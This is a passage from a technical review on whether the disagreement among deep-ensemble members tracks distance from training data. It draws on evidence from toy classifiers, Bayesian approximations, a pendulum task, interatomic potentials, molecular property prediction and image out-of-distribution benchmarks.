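Adding members of the same kind may not help much. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used ensembles of 20 networks for two-class problems and found no significant difference between 5 and 50 members. It also tested a "conflictual loss", which adds a term for artificial data to bias an equal number of members toward each class. This bias is meant to keep the members' predictions different where real data are scarce. If it works in a two-class problem, half the members vote for each class and disagreement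 reaches its maximum of ln 2.

### Whether the limit matters in practice

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and so an image cannot move outwards forever. The limit is more relevant for quantities such as time or price. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to models that predict a patient's disease score at a future date. On synthetic and real data, the predictions reached their far-away limit within a few years after the patient's last observation.

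Agreement far from the data can be justified, as it was for the periodic kernel. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electronic component. If the training data cover 10 to 120 °C and every component above 100 °C failed, then 500 °C is far outside the data, but a model can still predict failure with fairly high confidence.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict between members more than ignorance, so high disagreement also needs careful interpretation. In a two-class problem, members whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as if nothing were known about the right probability, have a mutual information of only 0.19 nats. The value is 0.69 if half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. Heiss and colleagues suggest treating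 every value above that of the even spread as high, without giving much weight to the differences between such values. By that rule, one dissenting member out of five is enough to mark a distant input as uncertain, because a 4 to 1 vote gives 0.50 nats, but an input on which all five confidently agree is still missed.

Predictive entropy would not detect it either. Predictive entropy and disagreement can differ in networks built from Gaussian bumps. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data, which is how they want a classifier to behave. In an ensemble of these networks, predictive entropy would be near its maximum there, but disagreement would be near zero because all members would make almost the same prediction.

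### Two ovals and two moons

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, tested how trained ensembles behave on two-dimensional data. Their formal definition of distance awareness requires an uncertainty score u of the form

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x)\big), \qquad d(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2$$

where x′ is a random training input, d is the average squared distance to the training data and v is a monotonic function.

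Taken literally, this definition is wrong for clustered data. The average squared straight-line distance to the training inputs equals the squared distance to their mean, plus a constant. If half the inputs are at −1 and half at +1, then d(x) = x² + 1, which is smallest in the empty gap at 0. Linear regression, whose uncertainty is also lowest there, would count as perfectly distance aware. Liu and colleagues' own example of a distance-aware model, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, would not, because it is more uncertain in the gap than at the clusters. Distance to the nearest training input would express their idea better.

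Liu and colleagues trained networks with 12 layers of 128 units on two toy problems and mapped the networks' uncertainty over the plane. In "two ovals", the classes form two flat clusters that a straight line can separate. In "two moons", they form two crescents that need a curved boundary. A third cluster, absent from training, served as unfamiliar data.

The Gaussian process was confident near the training data and uncertain everywhere else, including at the unfamiliar cluster. Deep ensembles and MC dropout were uncertain near the decision boundary and confident on both sides of it, even far from any data, so they gave the unfamiliar cluster low uncertainty. We would expect this pattern from the wedge example. The evidence comes from a few maps and one network design, but it directly contradicts the claim that the uncertainty of ordinary classifier ensembles measures distance from the training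 data.

In their longer paper, Liu and colleagues say that distance from the decision boundary and distance from the training data are both reasonable measures of uncertainty and deserve equal weight. An input near the boundary is hard to classify. The problem arises when someone uses an ensemble's uncertainty to judge distance from the training data, which it mostly doesn't measure.

Their remedy, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), needs only one network. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on distance in feature space, and limits how much each hidden layer can distort distances. The hidden layers have the form x + g(x). If g multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most c, where c < 1, each layer multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, so the hidden layers cannot map different inputs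 to the same point.

On both toy problems, SNGP's uncertainty map looked much like the Gaussian process's. The uncertainty of a version without the limit on the hidden layers still mostly followed the decision boundary, probably because its features discarded information irrelevant to the classes. The mathematical guarantee is quite weak for deep networks, though. With c = 0.5 and 12 layers, it allows distances to shrink by a factor of about 4,000.

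Heiss and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026 on another two-dimensional task. Their ensemble's uncertain region stayed close to the decision boundary and did not widen enough with distance from the data. In a trained example, the spread of the members' scores grew with distance while the spread of their probabilities shrank, as in ensemble A. This suggests that the scores contain information about distance that converting them to probabilities removes.

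Their method, JUCAL, is meant to recover that information by multiplying each member's deviation from the ensemble's average score by a factor $c_2$. With $c_2 = 2$, the rates in ensemble A become −0.6, 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6. One member now predicts the other class far from the data, and the limit of disagreement rises from 0 to 0.50. But JUCAL uses the $c_2$ that gives the best predictions on validation data. If those data resemble the training set, the chosen value is not guaranteed to be large enough to produce such disagreement in any particular direction.

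### What a Bayesian treatment limits

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied two-class BNNs with normally distributed weights. If the score at x has mean μ(x) and variance v(x), the model's confidence is approximately the logistic function of |z(x)|, where

$$z(x) = \frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}$$

Far out along a line, the mean grows in proportion to the distance, and the variance grows in proportion to the square of the distance. The numerator and denominator of z then grow at the same rate, so z approaches a constant and confidence stays below 1.

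The rates in ensemble A have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.32. For a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the formula gives a limiting confidence of about 0.94. The limit is below 1 because about 4% of draws from this distribution have a negative rate and predict the other class at any distance. An ensemble of five draws would have no negative rates about 82% of the time, and would then become completely confident.

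So the theorem guarantees nothing for an ordinary ensemble. Its upper limit on confidence is below 1 only if the weights vary in every direction of weight space. The weights of five trained networks vary in at most four independent directions, so the smallest variance is zero and the upper limit is 1.

For the Bayesian models, Kristiadi and colleagues found that a normal distribution over only the last layer's weights was often enough. They trained networks to separate two similar classes of images, then tested them on noise images with every pixel multiplied by 100. An ordinary network trained on digits was more confident about the noise than about familiar images, so using its confidence to tell them apart gave an AUROC of 0.002. With a normal distribution over the last layer's weights, the AUROC was 0.996.

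The last-layer treatment was less reliable with more classes. With all ten digits and noise multiplied by 2,000, its average confidence on the noise was still 99.9%, with an AUROC of 0.096. An approximation that covered every layer lowered the confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.973. For CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the last-layer version reached an AUROC of 1.000. Kristiadi and colleagues set the width of the prior for all these models using noise images as examples of unfamiliar data, which helped the models somewhat.

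Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, are more positive about last-layer methods. They compared Bayesian linear models built on the last layer's features with ones built on the gradients with respect to all the weights. The two gave similar uncertainty maps on the two-moons dataset and performed comparably across a wide range of larger tasks. These results come from typical tasks, so they do not rule out failures at extreme distances like the one with ten digits.

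A limit below 1 can still be much too high. In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) scaled up test images and found that a last-layer Bayesian digit network stayed far more confident than the ideal of 0.1 for ten classes. To correct this, they add to the scores a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The variance then outgrows the mean, z shrinks toward zero and all classes become equally probable.

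This addition measures distance from the origin, on the assumption that the data lie there. Its variance is zero at the origin, so in its basic form it could not detect a gap in the middle of the dataset. Kristiadi and colleagues also applied it to the network's internal representations, which made the region of low added variance fit the data more tightly.

### Gaps between clusters

An input in a gap has training data on both sides, so a model can be wrong about it without extrapolating to extreme values. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a popular approximation fails on such inputs. They trained small networks on a noisy sine wave with inputs in two separate clusters, then compared the uncertainty inside the clusters with the uncertainty between them.

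HMC was confident at the clusters and uncertain between them. The linearised Laplace approximation, the kind of method Williams and colleagues used for their small network, was too. Mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, was about as confident in the gap as at the clusters. Since HMC used the same network and prior, the mean-field approximation must have caused this overconfidence.

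Foong and colleagues prove why for a simple case with one layer of ReLU units, fixed input weights $u_i$ and $v_i$, and independent output weights $w_i$ and b. The variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \mathrm{Var}[b] + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0,\,u_i x + v_i)^2$$

Every term in the sum is flat or curves upwards, so the total cannot form a hump between two low points. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 everywhere between them. A model that is uncertain only in the gap needs correlated weights, so that when one weight changes the function in the gap, others can change to preserve the fit at the clusters. When Foong and colleagues allowed the output weights to be correlated, uncertainty in the gap rose.

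A later paper, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), repeated the comparison with five inputs. The exact posterior of an infinitely wide network was more uncertain between the clusters than at them, but mean-field inference and MC dropout were often more confident between them.

Deep ensembles avoid this failure because each member is a complete network whose weights were trained together. The members can therefore disagree in a gap, but they do not always do so. In classification, disagreement should depend on which classes surround the gap. If the clusters on either side belong to different classes, each member must place its boundary somewhere between them, and the members disagree where their boundaries differ. If both clusters belong to the same class, all the members can predict that class with high confidence throughout the gap.

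*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) tested small ensembles on the two-moons dataset after removing the training points in a central square. The ensembles' uncertainty changed abruptly from place to place, and their disagreement only roughly marked the areas with less data. HMC separated the two kinds of uncertainty more smoothly and gave the clearest signal.

For real data, Foong and colleagues introduced "gap splits". They sort a regression dataset by one input, hold out the middle third for testing and train on the rest. On two of the datasets, a single ordinary network and the mean-field method gave the correct outputs an average log-probability dozens or even hundreds of nats lower than linearised Laplace did. On three others, the ordinary network did about as well as the Bayesian methods. A gap therefore doesn't always make a model fail, and a good test score may only mean that the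 model interpolated well.

*Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) tested ensembles, which Foong and colleagues had not. All the methods it compared tended to predict worse on gap splits than on ordinary ones. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still uses these splits and adds a synthetic problem with three clusters. The exact Gaussian process posterior for this problem is known, so the uncertainty can be checked directly, which prediction scores don't allow.

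*Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), which includes ensembles of 20 networks, made gaps only in inputs that correlate strongly with the output. It explains that a model doesn't need to be more uncertain in a gap along an input that is useless for prediction. Its predictions would be the same inside the gap as on both sides. Such a gap still contains no training data, so even an ensemble with ideal uncertainty about the labels could miss it.

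## A pendulum and atomic forces: inputs moved out of range by known amounts

In physics and chemistry, researchers can move an input out of the training range by a chosen amount and still calculate the correct output. This lets them check whether an ensemble's uncertainty rises with distance from the data, and whether it rises as fast as the error. If the uncertainty rises only slightly while the error grows much larger, the ensemble may still flag unfamiliar inputs, but its error bars will be too small.

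### A pendulum under stronger gravity

The task in *Deeply Uncertain*, by Caldeira and Nord, is a standard exercise for physics undergraduates: estimate the gravitational acceleration g from measurements of a pendulum. For small swings, g depends only on the pendulum's length L and its period T:

$$g = 4\pi^2\,\frac{L}{T^2}$$

Each network receives 13 numbers: the length, ten noisy measurements of the period, and the mass and largest angle, which don't affect the answer. The 90,000 simulated training pendulums had g between 5 and 15 m/s² and lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 m. The noise was 2% for the length and between 1% and 20% for the period.

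Caldeira and Nord compared three methods: a deep ensemble, a BNN that uses variational inference, and concrete dropout, a version of MC dropout that learns how often to switch off the units in each layer. Each method produced ten predictions per pendulum. In one test, they moved g outside the training range but kept the length inside it. In another, they increased the length to as much as 1.6 m but kept g inside its range.

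Epistemic uncertainty rose slowly for the ensemble and the BNN in both tests. For concrete dropout, it was zero for most inputs, however far they were from the training data. Training had reduced each unit's probability of being switched off to less than 0.0001. With 300 hidden units, ten passes would together switch off fewer than 0.3 units on average, so the ten predictions were usually identical.

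When g rose above 15, all three methods kept predicting values near 15. The error therefore grew almost one for one with g, and the epistemic uncertainty was far smaller than the error.

The networks probably learned this ceiling correctly. The period measurements are noisy, so a surprisingly short period could come from an unlucky set of readings. Among training pendulums with similar readings, the average g cannot exceed 15, because no training pendulum had a higher value. A network that predicts this average will stay below 15 for any input, and the same applies to every member of an ensemble.

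The inputs also look ordinary, because only the combination of length and period is new. A pendulum 0.5 m long with g = 20 has a period of about 1 second, and the training periods ran from about 0.7 to 2.5 seconds.

For the longer pendulums, Caldeira and Nord checked whether the error bars had the right size. If errors are normal, 68% of true values should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, 95% within two, and so on. The miscalibration area summarises the gaps between these target shares and the actual ones. It is 0 for perfect error bars and 0.5 at worst. These are averages over six runs:

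| Method | 0.2–0.8 m (training range) | 0.8–1.2 m | 1.2–1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| BNN | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.067 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Caldeira and Nord report that all three methods understated the error for the longest pendulums. The ensemble's score there was only slightly worse than in the training range, so it understated the error by much less than in the test with g. But these scores use total uncertainty, which includes the estimated noise. Since the period noise could be as high as 20%, the noise term may have hidden that the ensemble members disagreed too little.

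They recommend ensembles over the other two methods. They also conclude that an ensemble could help detect unfamiliar inputs, but that the size of its epistemic uncertainty is unreliable on such inputs.

### Errors that all members share

A short calculation shows how disagreement can fall so far behind. If y is the correct output, then for any ensemble

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - y)^2 = (\bar\mu - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

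The left side is the members' average squared error, and the right side is the squared error of their mean prediction plus the disagreement. Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that differs between members.

Suppose the true g is 20 and five members predict 14.4, 14.6, 14.7, 14.8 and 15.0. Their mean, 14.7, is 5.3 too low, but their standard deviation is only 0.2. Their average squared error is 28.13, of which disagreement between members contributes 0.04.

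The members' average squared error is thus at least as large as their disagreement, so high disagreement reliably indicates large errors. Errors can also be large when disagreement is low, because the members may all be wrong in the same way. The variance of a ReLU regression ensemble can grow without limit along a line, but the error can grow faster.

Researchers who model atoms have worried for some time that all the members of an ensemble could share a bias and make the same confident mistake. *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022) describes this risk.

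### Indoor photographs as unfamiliar data

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) reports an earlier and more encouraging result. Kendall and Gal trained some networks on the Make3D dataset to estimate the distance to the object at each pixel of a photograph, and others on the CamVid dataset to label each pixel of road scenes. They then ran both kinds of network on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes.

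They estimated epistemic uncertainty with MC dropout, using 50 passes per image, and did not test an ensemble. The table gives the average epistemic variance. For the labelling task, this is the variance of the class scores, in thousandths, so the two tasks are on different scales.

| Task and training data | Test images from the same dataset | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, a quarter of Make3D | 7.73 | 15.0 |
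| Depth, all of Make3D | 2.78 | 4.87 |
| Labels, a quarter of CamVid | 1.96 | 10.9 |
| Labels, all of CamVid | 1.36 | 11.8 |

Every network was more uncertain about the indoor scenes, by a factor of roughly 2 for depth and 6 to 9 for labels. Aleatoric uncertainty didn't rise consistently, and for depth it fell slightly. This supports the detection claim for dropout. The dropout rate was fixed at 20% here, but for the pendulum it could shrink to almost nothing, which probably explains why uncertainty didn't rise there.

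However, the depth network trained on a quarter of the data was more uncertain about familiar images (7.73) than the one trained on all of it was about indoor scenes (4.87). So one cannot judge an input's distance from the training data by its uncertainty without knowing which model produced it.

More training data from Make3D also reduced uncertainty about the indoor scenes by two thirds, although none of the added images came from the indoor dataset. More training data from CamVid did not reduce that uncertainty. This fits the earlier point that extra data in one place may or may not constrain the model's predictions elsewhere.

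Kendall and Gal give no errors for the indoor scenes, so their results can't show whether uncertainty rose fast enough.

### Stretching and compressing carbon

Simulations of molecules and materials need the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, can calculate both, but it is slow, so many researchers now train a neural network, called an interatomic potential, to imitate it. They often use the disagreement among an ensemble of these networks to decide which arrangements of atoms need a new DFT calculation.

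This is a good setting for testing ensemble disagreement because DFT results contain almost no random noise, so nearly all of a network's error is epistemic. Researchers can also run DFT on any arrangement of atoms, however strange.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the distance claim most directly, in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They trained networks on about 4,300 arrangements of carbon atoms in graphene, graphite and diamond. They then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with those from DFT. For graphene and graphite, they extended the range to 20%.

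They built four ensembles of 100 members each. One used different starting weights, as a standard deep ensemble does. The other three used bootstrap resamples, dropout, and snapshots of a single network at different stages of training, respectively.

For graphene and graphite near their normal spacing, the DFT energies lay within one standard deviation of the predictions. As the crystals left the region that the training data covered, uncertainty rose modestly, more slowly than the error. The uncertainty then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. Kurniawan and colleagues saw this pattern in all four kinds of ensemble and in all three materials.

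This is clear evidence against the distance claim in regression, where theory had supported the claim more than in classification. Small ensemble size can't explain the result either, because with 100 members the estimated standard deviation varies randomly by only about 7%.

Diamond was the worst case. When the researchers stretched it, the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising, and most DFT values lay outside the one-standard-deviation band. Although the training set contained 759 arrangements of diamond, the numerical descriptions of each atom's surroundings that the networks receive hardly overlapped between the test crystals and the training data.

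One possible cause is the networks' tanh units. Their outputs level off, so the members' variance must eventually stop growing. Graphene's lattice constant, which sets the spacing of its atoms, is normally about 2.46 Å. When it was reduced to 2.0 Å, nearly all the final units were at their limits and uncertainty was low. At 2.3 Å, the units were more spread out and uncertainty was higher. But the units were also at their limits near the normal spacing, well inside the training data, which complicates this explanation.

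Kurniawan and colleagues also tested SchNet, a differently designed network that represents atoms as a graph. Its predictions were again overconfident outside the training data, and in some cases its uncertainty levelled off. They did not determine the cause.

In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) had already found in four case studies that such ensembles are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. They concluded that users must calibrate the uncertainty separately for each material and network design. Calibration usually means rescaling, which helps if the uncertainty is too small by a constant factor. But rescaling doesn't change how the inputs rank, so it can't fix the pattern in carbon.

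### Comparing ensembles with distance

Chemists can also recognise unfamiliar inputs more directly by measuring how far they are from the training examples, using a fixed description of each molecule or the network's own feature space.

Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, compared these distances with an ensemble. Their networks predicted the energy difference between two spin states of metal complexes. From a database of real compounds, the researchers chose 116 test complexes that were unlike the 1,901 complexes in their data. The average error on these was 8.6 kcal/mol, compared with 1.5 on the training set.

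Distance in feature space has no natural units, so the researchers converted it into an error estimate using a formula in which the error variance grows with distance. They fitted the formula's two constants on about 20 of the test complexes. The table compares the resulting error bars with those from a ten-member ensemble and MC dropout. If the errors were normal and the error bars ideal, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation and about 5% beyond two.

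| Method | Errors within one standard deviation | Errors beyond two |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in feature space | 77% | 8% |
| Ensemble | 44% | 23% |
| MC dropout | 37% | 34% |

For one iron complex, the prediction was wrong by 33.3 kcal/mol, but the ensemble's standard deviation was only 4.3. The distance-based estimate was 17.2, which is still too small but much closer to the actual error.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because Janet and colleagues calibrated the distance on test data but not the ensemble's spread. All three measures were about equally correlated with the size of the error, so the ensemble ranked the predictions by likely error about as well as distance did. Its main fault was that its error bars were too small. The members were also trained on different 90% portions of the data, which is not standard for deep ensembles.

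They repeated the comparison on QM9, a collection of small organic molecules, training on 5% of it. The shares of errors within one standard deviation were again 44% for the ensemble and 77% for distance in feature space. Distance in the fixed description of each molecule was a poor guide to error, because there were as many large errors at short distances as at long ones.

Janet and colleagues also mention that ensembles can fail completely, because a strong enough penalty on large weights can make the variance approach zero very far from the data. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) repeats this concern and uses distance to the training data instead.

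The linear model from the section on wide networks suggests that this happens because a penalty that pulls every weight toward zero gradually erases what remains of the random starting weights, and the disagreement along with it. Anchoring avoids this loss of disagreement.

### Mixed results on ranking errors

No method was consistently best in later studies. In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles of 16 networks, two kinds of distance and several other methods on five sets of molecules. They compared uncertainty with error using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the predictions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

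No method ranked errors reliably on every dataset. Errors were particularly hard to rank on the lipophilicity dataset, which measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Its measurements are very noisy, and neither disagreement nor distance could predict the errors this noise causes.

The standard ensemble consistently underestimated its errors. Hirschfeld and colleagues also split the data so that test molecules tended to have different core structures from the training molecules. On one dataset, this split made the miscalibration area for several methods, including the ensemble, several times larger than on any random split. Rankings by uncertainty usually became only slightly worse, so the size of the uncertainty was affected more than its order, as with the metal complexes.

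Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, moved inputs outside the training range by known amounts of energy. They trained networks on 78 shapes of the ammonia molecule with energies between 0 and 5 kcal/mol, then tested them on 200 shapes with energies from 0 to 100 kcal/mol, two for each 1 kcal/mol interval.

They compared an ensemble with an explicit density model, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training examples in feature space. Both ranked the force errors well and did better than two methods in which a single network predicts its own uncertainty. But on a test set of small organic molecules that resembled the training data, the density model did worst on every measure, although the differences were within the error bars.

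The test shapes may make all the methods look better than they are, however. Tan and colleagues had collected them in trial runs by searching for shapes with high uncertainty. Such a search is unlikely to find shapes for which the predictions are wrong but the uncertainty is low.

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from the choice of feature space. *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) reports that distance in feature space outperformed ensembles at predicting errors in the energies of relaxed structures, in which the atoms have settled into a stable arrangement. But the result depended heavily on which features were used. For the network EquiformerV2, features from a less accurate network gave better-calibrated uncertainty than its own.

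### A three-member ensemble that beats distance

The newest comparison strongly favours ensembles. In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) trained three networks of the same design on 30,000 structures from OMat24, a large materials dataset. They then measured how well different scores ranked the force errors on each atom, on other OMat24 structures and on SMAX, an unfamiliar dataset.

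Their own score, CALM, groups the training examples into clusters in feature space and measures the distance from a new atom to the nearest cluster. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as longer in directions where the cluster is narrow. They also tried other features, and separately tested whether each score detected crystals under strong compression and stretching.

| Score | Rank correlation, OMat24 | Rank correlation, SMAX | Notices compression | Notices stretching |
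|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-member ensemble | 0.722 | 0.846 | yes | yes |
| CALM distance | 0.376 | 0.539 | yes | yes |
| Distance, features not normalised | 0.383 | 0.600 | yes | no |
| Distance, last hidden layer | 0.184 | 0.468 | yes | yes |

Averaging CALM over neighbouring atoms raised its correlations to 0.497 and 0.617, still well below the ensemble's. Lysogorskiy and colleagues developed CALM because it adds only a few percent to the computation needed to run one large model, whereas running three models takes about three times as much.

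The feature-space distance missed stretching because these networks use only neighbours within a fixed cutoff. As a crystal expands, its atoms' neighbours move beyond the cutoff and the features shrink toward zero, which lies within the broad range of the training examples. The crystal can therefore become less like anything in the training set while its features move back toward the middle of the training data.

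The ensemble passed the stretching test because its spread in energy rose at least tenfold. This is consistent with the carbon results, since a spread can rise tenfold and then level off. Lysogorskiy and colleagues caution that low disagreement doesn't prove that a structure resembles the training data.

The ensemble's success is a problem for the density claim. Within one cluster, the Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs exactly as a Gaussian density would, so CALM is close to a density score. If the ensemble's disagreement ranked atoms in the same order as CALM, both would have the same correlation with the error. Their correlations are very different, so the disagreement must contain information about errors that CALM lacks. This information makes the ensemble better at detecting errors but a worse substitute for density, at least for density in this feature space.

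### Large errors on familiar molecules

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*. They trained four copies of AIMNet2, a network for molecules, and tested them on 3.76 million molecules outside the training set. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement, adjusted for molecule size, and the error in energy was only 0.229.

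They also used disagreement to classify predictions as reliable (error below 1.64 kcal/mol) or unreliable. Treating the half with lower disagreement as reliable gave an accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 60% for calling every prediction reliable.

That baseline makes the ensemble look worse than it is. Because 60% of the predictions were reliable, a random score that also labelled half of them reliable would be right 50% of the time, and a perfect ranking would be right 90%. The ensemble did only slightly better than chance. PROBE, a small classifier that Mehdi and colleagues trained on the network's internal features and known errors, reached 71.6%.

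The gap between 0.229 here and 0.846 on SMAX doesn't necessarily mean that one ensemble was much better. Suppose that errors are normal and that a method gives exactly the right standard deviation for each prediction. The correlation between the logarithms of uncertainty and error is then about 0.41 if the standard deviations typically differ from their middle value by a factor of 1.6, and about 0.87 if they typically differ by a factor of 7. A test set that mixes very easy and very hard inputs therefore produces a higher correlation, even if the uncertainties are equally good. The two correlations are also for different quantities, since one is for energies of whole molecules and the other is for forces on single atoms.

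Mehdi and colleagues left a test on deliberately unfamiliar chemistry for future work. Their result mainly shows that an ensemble's prediction can be badly wrong on inputs from a familiar collection even when its members disagree little.

### Choosing new calculations

Many chemists mostly want to know whether disagreement between the networks helps them find useful new training data. Tan and colleagues tested this on ammonia. They searched for new molecular shapes with high uncertainty, added 40 of them to the training data over two rounds, and ran simulations with the retrained networks.

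At first, 50% of the simulations with the ensemble stayed physically sensible, and 33% of those using the network with the density model did. After the two rounds, the share had risen by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points for the ensemble and by 52 for the network with the density model. But only the ensemble then predicted the correct energy barrier for turning the molecule inside out.

The two methods also chose different shapes. Most of the ensemble's had energies below 30 kcal/mol, while many of the density model's were between 70 and 90. So the two scores can lead a search to different shapes even where both rank errors well. The search also multiplied uncertainty by an estimate of each shape's probability, based on its predicted energy, so Tan and colleagues did not rely on uncertainty alone to keep the new shapes realistic.

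Mehdi and colleagues ran a larger comparison, adding a million molecules in each of two rounds from a pool of about 20 million. Choosing by ensemble disagreement reduced the root-mean-square error from 3.030 to 2.817 kcal/mol, or 7%. Choosing with PROBE reduced it from 3.234 to 2.709, or 16%. They describe the result as suggestive, because they ran each method only once and retrained four networks for the ensemble but only one for PROBE. They also didn't test molecules chosen at random, so the 7% could be due to having two million more examples.

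## Image and medical benchmarks: ensembles beside explicit density and distance scores

A chemist can stretch a crystal by 5% and then by 10%, but there is no agreed way to move a photograph a set distance from the training data. Researchers who work with images therefore usually train on one dataset and check whether an uncertainty score separates its test images from those of another. Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation for detecting unfamiliar inputs to these benchmarks.

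### What a benchmark can show

AUROC, the usual metric, depends only on how a score orders pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. With 10,000 images in each dataset, there are 100 million such pairs. There are almost as many pairs in which both images come from the same dataset, and their order doesn't affect the result. A score of 0 for every familiar image and 1 for every unfamiliar one would therefore reach a perfect AUROC without showing how far any image is from the training data.

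A high AUROC therefore supports the detection claim for the two datasets tested. The distance claim also requires the score to rank the unfamiliar images correctly among themselves, and the density claim requires this for the familiar images as well. Two scores can have the same AUROC and still rank every pair of images within each dataset in opposite ways. So an ensemble's uncertainty may not track density even if the ensemble does as well as a density model on a benchmark.

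Most of the results below use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The unfamiliar images often come from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, or from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different classes.

### Unseen classes and graded corruption

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their ensembles on classes that the networks had never seen. In one test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions on the letters rose as they added members, while MC dropout remained confident about some letters. This was early evidence that ensemble uncertainty can detect unfamiliar inputs, though mostly for predictive entropy and not for disagreement between members.

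In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested models on images corrupted by blur, noise and other alterations of increasing severity, and ensembles generally performed best. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this study and another independent benchmark with making ensembles the de facto standard, ahead of approximate Bayesian methods in accuracy, calibration and detection. They add that the advantage shrinks once the ensemble's members are properly calibrated.

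*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) follows the same protocol with a more recent ensemble trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Accuracy | Predictive entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 0.136 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest corruption | 57.5% | 0.593 | 0.176 |
| SVHN | none possible | 0.829 | 0.277 |

Average disagreement rose in the desired order, and the AUROC for SVHN was 0.924. But uncertainty rose too little on the corrupted images, where the ensemble's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with less than 1 point on the clean images.

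Graded corruption comes closer than other benchmarks to a test of distance, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which can make even a single network less confident. *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) reports how well a single network's plain confidence separates clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) rose from 56 at the mildest corruption to 75 at the strongest, where 100 is perfect and a random score gets 50 if the two groups are the same size. Separation that improves with severity is therefore not specific to ensemble disagreement, and it may reflect difficulty as much as distance.

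### A density fitted to one network's features

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles directly with an explicit density. The claim about density goes back to a 2018 paper by Smith and Yarin Gal, who is also a co-author of the 2023 paper.

Their method needs only one network. They train a classifier, run the training images through it once, and record the features z from its last convolutional layer. They then fit one Gaussian to the features of each class y. The density of a new image's features is the sum over classes, weighted by how common each class is:

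$$q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\,q(y)$$

An image with a low q(z) counts as unfamiliar. The method does not use any unfamiliar images for training.

The table gives the AUROC for this density and for ensembles of five networks (three for ImageNet). "Entropy" in the third column is the entropy of a single ordinary network's prediction.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | One network, entropy | One network, feature density | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, disagreement |
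|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.603 | 0.624 |

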